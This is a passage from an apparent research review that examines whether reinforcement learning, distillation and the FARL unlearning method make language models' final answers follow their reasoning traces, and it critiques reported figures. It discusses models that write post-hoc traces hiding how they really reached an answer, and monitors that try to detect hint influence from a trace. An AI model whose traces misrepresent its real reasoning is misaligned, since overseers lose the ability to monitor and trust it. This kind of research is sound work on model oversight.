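| Jia and colleagues | Five image benchmarks | 19.2% | 3.0% | 53.6% | 55.9% |

The accuracy gains are less secure than the gains in consistency. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.2 points on three video benchmarks, but most of it comes from a 4.8-point gain on MMVU, which they also used to compare reward settings. Lin and colleagues report a 7.5-point gain when counting only answers that are both right and consistent, but plain accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, with a gain in medicine and a loss in law. Across the four models that Cao and colleagues trained, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15.

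A consistency reward also doesn't specify whether the model should learn to give the answer its trace reaches or to write traces that reach the answer it would have given anyway. On the puzzles that Cao and colleagues used, right answers with inconsistent traces fell from 12.9% to 2.9% of responses, while total accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. The answers may have stayed much the same while the traces changed to fit them. If so, training replaced the contradictions with post-hoc explanations, which are harder to detect. Inserting errors into the traces before and after training, and checking whether the answers changed, would help distinguish the two outcomes.

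### Reinforcement learning against distillation

Wang and colleagues compared the eleven models from their main experiment and found that distilled models gave both planted answers (T-PSR) and cued answers (R-PSR) more often than the models in their reinforcement-learning group. They argue that this is because distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher's responses, which encourages it to memorize answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards methods that carry over to new questions.

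The comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups differ in base model and pretraining data as well as training method. The groups are also not cleanly divided by training method. Three of the six models in the reinforcement-learning group are Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which learned to reason largely by distillation from bigger Qwen3 models, according to Qwen's technical report.

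Wang and colleagues also made a better comparison by testing distilled models before and after further training with GRPO. The training made R1-Llama-8B more resistant to both perturbations, lowering its rate of cued answers from 37.8% to 25.9% and its rate of planted answers from 38.1% to 26.2%. R1-Qwen-7B gave fewer cued answers after the training but more planted ones.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports another apparently favorable result. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and R1-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format. They then measured how well a monitor model could detect from the trace whether an inserted hint had influenced the response. Their score multiplies the share of influenced responses the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced responses it clears, so rates of 80% and 70% give a score of 0.56.

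The score rose early and then mostly stalled, but the results depended heavily on the training data. With mathematics training, the two models' average score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Science training slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on science questions.

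This kind of improvement is weak evidence about how often answers contradict traces, since a trace can mention a hint and still reach a different conclusion from the answer. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on their traces. Higher scores often went with less attention to the trace during the answer, though attention is an imperfect measure of how much the trace influences the answer.

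### Whether subject, format or measure explains the conflict

Some studies find that reinforcement learning loosens the link, and others that it strengthens it. The subject of the training questions seems to matter more than the presence of images, which can't explain the difference because inconsistency also rose sharply in the model that Lin and colleagues trained on legal questions without images. When Jia and colleagues trained their image model on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, inconsistency on the five image benchmarks fell from 5.04% to 3.44% and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. During that training, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of the responses inspected at each checkpoint, compared with 6.2% to 10.8% in training on image questions.

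That fits the idea that the reward favors whichever is more reliable, the trace or the direct answer. In a multi-step arithmetic problem, a model that ignores its working will usually be wrong. Wang and colleagues also used mathematics and logic for their GRPO training, which could partly explain their more favorable result. But Cao and colleagues found plenty of inconsistency after training on mathematics problems with images, so training on mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that answers will follow traces.

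Answer format in testing and answer format in training have to be considered separately. Jia and colleagues found that the format of the test questions makes little difference to the direction of change.

| Test questions | Inconsistent before training | After outcome-only training | After training with the ranking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice (1,990) | 5.88% | 20.40% | 3.12% |
| Open-ended (510) | 1.76% | 14.71% | 2.75% |

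The format of the training questions could matter more, because an unsupported guess among four options gets the reward a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues found that training on open-ended versions of their questions barely changed average consistency, from 90.5% to 89.9%, while training on the multiple-choice versions lowered it to 75.3%. But the open-ended training also reduced the share of answers that were both right and consistent, from 35.5% to 30.8%, so the model may have stayed consistent because it learned little from the reward. Format also can't explain why these results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who trained on multiple-choice questions too.

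The measures probably explain more of the apparent conflict between the results. A model that had learned to ignore its trace would have a low R-PSR and could still contradict its trace more often, so the same model could produce both kinds of result.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GRPO lowered the share of traces that agreed with their answers, but it raised the share of answers that stayed the same when the options were shuffled, from 31.4% to 49.8% on MMVU. Many traces ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C stands for a different option, so a model that copies the letter from its trace changes its answer and fails the test. Less copying would improve the shuffling score and could also produce more mismatches between trace and answer in ordinary responses.

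The studies also started with different kinds of models. Wang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues trained models that already wrote long traces, while Lin and colleagues and Jia and colleagues trained ordinary instruction-following models. Models may learn to bypass short traces more easily. Testing the same checkpoints with both the perturbations and a contradiction judge would distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no contradiction rate for the models they trained.

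### FARL: unlearning the direct answer

If remembered answers earn undeserved rewards, removing them during training should leave the model with more reason to work things out. Wang and colleagues built their own training method, forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL), on this idea. It alternates GRPO with unlearning:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, save a copy of the model as a reference.
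2. Take a batch of questions with their correct answers, and have the model write eight responses to each question.
3. Score the final answers, compute the advantages and update the model with GRPO.
4. Update the model again to make the correct answer less likely when it comes directly after the question, with no trace in between.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

The unlearning step trains the model against correct answers, but it targets a different probability from GRPO. GRPO can raise the probability of B after the question and a trace, p(B | x, z), while unlearning lowers the probability of B after the question alone, p(B | x). The hope is that the model will still reach B through reasoning but no longer produce it directly from the question.

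The unlearning step uses negative preference optimization (NPO), which minimizes this loss:

L = −β × log σ(−R), where R = (1/|y|) × Σ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

Here π is the current model's probability for each token of the answer y, π_ref is the reference copy's, and σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). R is the average change in log-probability since the copy was made. If nothing has changed, R is 0 and the loss is 0.693β. If the answer has become half as likely, the loss falls to 0.405β. The gradient with respect to R also falls, from 0.5β to 0.33β, so the method suppresses an answer less strongly as the answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.01.

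They trained R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions from MMLU and kept another 147 for validation. For comparison, they trained some copies with GRPO alone and others with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct answers without traces. In the tables, the cue and the planted answer point to different wrong answers, and length is the average number of tokens in a response. The first table is for R1-Llama-8B.

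| Method | R-PSR | T-PSR | Length, math | Accuracy, math | Length, other subjects | Accuracy, other subjects | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.378 | 0.381 | 1,537.9 | 0.725 | 1,386.2 | 0.716 | – |
| SFT | 0.392 | 0.311 | 1,381.7 | 0.787 | 1,207.3 | 0.732 | 10 min |
| GRPO | 0.259 | 0.262 | 1,854.0 | 0.869 | 1,844.4 | 0.745 | 4 h 6 min |
| FARL | 0.197 | 0.234 | 1,914.0 | 0.891 | 1,896.9 | 0.757 | 4 h 26 min |

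FARL does best on both perturbations and on accuracy, and takes about 20 minutes of extra training. In the text, Wang and colleagues quote relative gains over the base model, so their 22.8% improvement in mathematics is a rise of 16.6 percentage points, of which GRPO alone accounts for 14.4.

The results for R1-Qwen-7B are less tidy.

| Method | R-PSR | T-PSR | Length, math | Accuracy, math | Length, other subjects | Accuracy, other subjects | Training time |
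|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.762 | 0.059 | 1,244.0 | 0.769 | 1,237.6 | 0.690 | – |
| SFT | 0.735 | 0.073 | 1,177.8 | 0.758 | 1,412.2 | 0.687 | 10 min |
| GRPO | 0.356 | 0.231 | 1,481.9 | 0.932 | 1,486.4 | 0.712 | 4 h 10 min |
| FARL | 0.295 | 0.201 | 1,660.8 | 0.924 | 1,633.5 | 0.724 | 4 h 23 min |

Three statements in the paper don't match this table:

- Wang and colleagues write that FARL reduced the overall perturbation rate by 60.4%. The two scores sum to 0.821 for the base model and 0.496 for FARL, a reduction of 39.6%. The 60.4% is the share that remained.
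- They write that FARL had the strongest accuracy gains both in mathematics and elsewhere, but GRPO alone was more accurate in mathematics, at 0.932 against 0.924.
- They conclude that FARL makes reasoning dominant. T-PSR, their own measure of retrieval, more than tripled, from 0.059 to 0.201.

T-PSR may have risen only because training weakened the cue. The base model gave the cued answer so often that the planted answer had little chance to appear, and with a weaker cue it could appear more often. If so, T-PSR from the conflict condition can't serve as a separate measure of how much a model retrieves.

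### What the gain over GRPO shows about memory

Only the comparison with GRPO tests the unlearning step, and it shows modest but similar effects in both models. FARL lowered R-PSR by about 6 percentage points and T-PSR by about 3, and raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.2 points. The accuracy gain was measured on many questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The tables have no error bars, however, so differences between training runs could. In mathematics, if the scores come from the 147 validation questions, FARL leads by about three questions in R1-Llama-8B and trails by about one in R1-Qwen-7B.

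Even if the gains are real, they may not come from forgetting memorized answers. The unlearning step applies to every training question, whether or not the model had memorized the answer. The model may have had little to forget, since the one in the locality check by Wang and colleagues did little better than guessing when it answered without a trace. The unlearning loss fell during training, so the direct answers did become less likely, but a model can assign some probability to the right letter without having memorized it.

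Longer reasoning is another plausible explanation. Penalizing answers that come straight after the question may teach the model to write more before answering. In mathematics, FARL's responses were 3% longer than GRPO's for R1-Llama-8B and 12% longer for R1-Qwen-7B. Extra reasoning could raise accuracy and make the model harder to mislead without removing any particular memory.

T-PSR can't settle the question, because it measures how easily experimenters can plant a *new* wrong answer after training, while FARL makes the model unlearn old correct ones. Using SFT to train R1-Llama-8B to give correct answers without traces should strengthen direct retrieval, yet T-PSR fell from 0.381 to 0.311. Stronger memories of the correct answers may have made wrong ones harder to plant. This suggests that a lower T-PSR can accompany either more or less memorization.

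Wang and colleagues also analyzed the shape of 100 traces by grouping similar steps into a graph. After FARL, they found more loops back to earlier ideas and closer connections between steps. These findings describe only the trace and don't show that the answer follows from it.

A control that unlearned an unrelated answer after each question would show whether it matters which answer is unlearned. If the gains remained, forgetting the shortcut couldn't be the cause. If they disappeared, researchers could test the same models without traces to see whether direct recall had dropped most on the questions where FARL helped. They could also have a judge count how many final answers still contradicted their traces.
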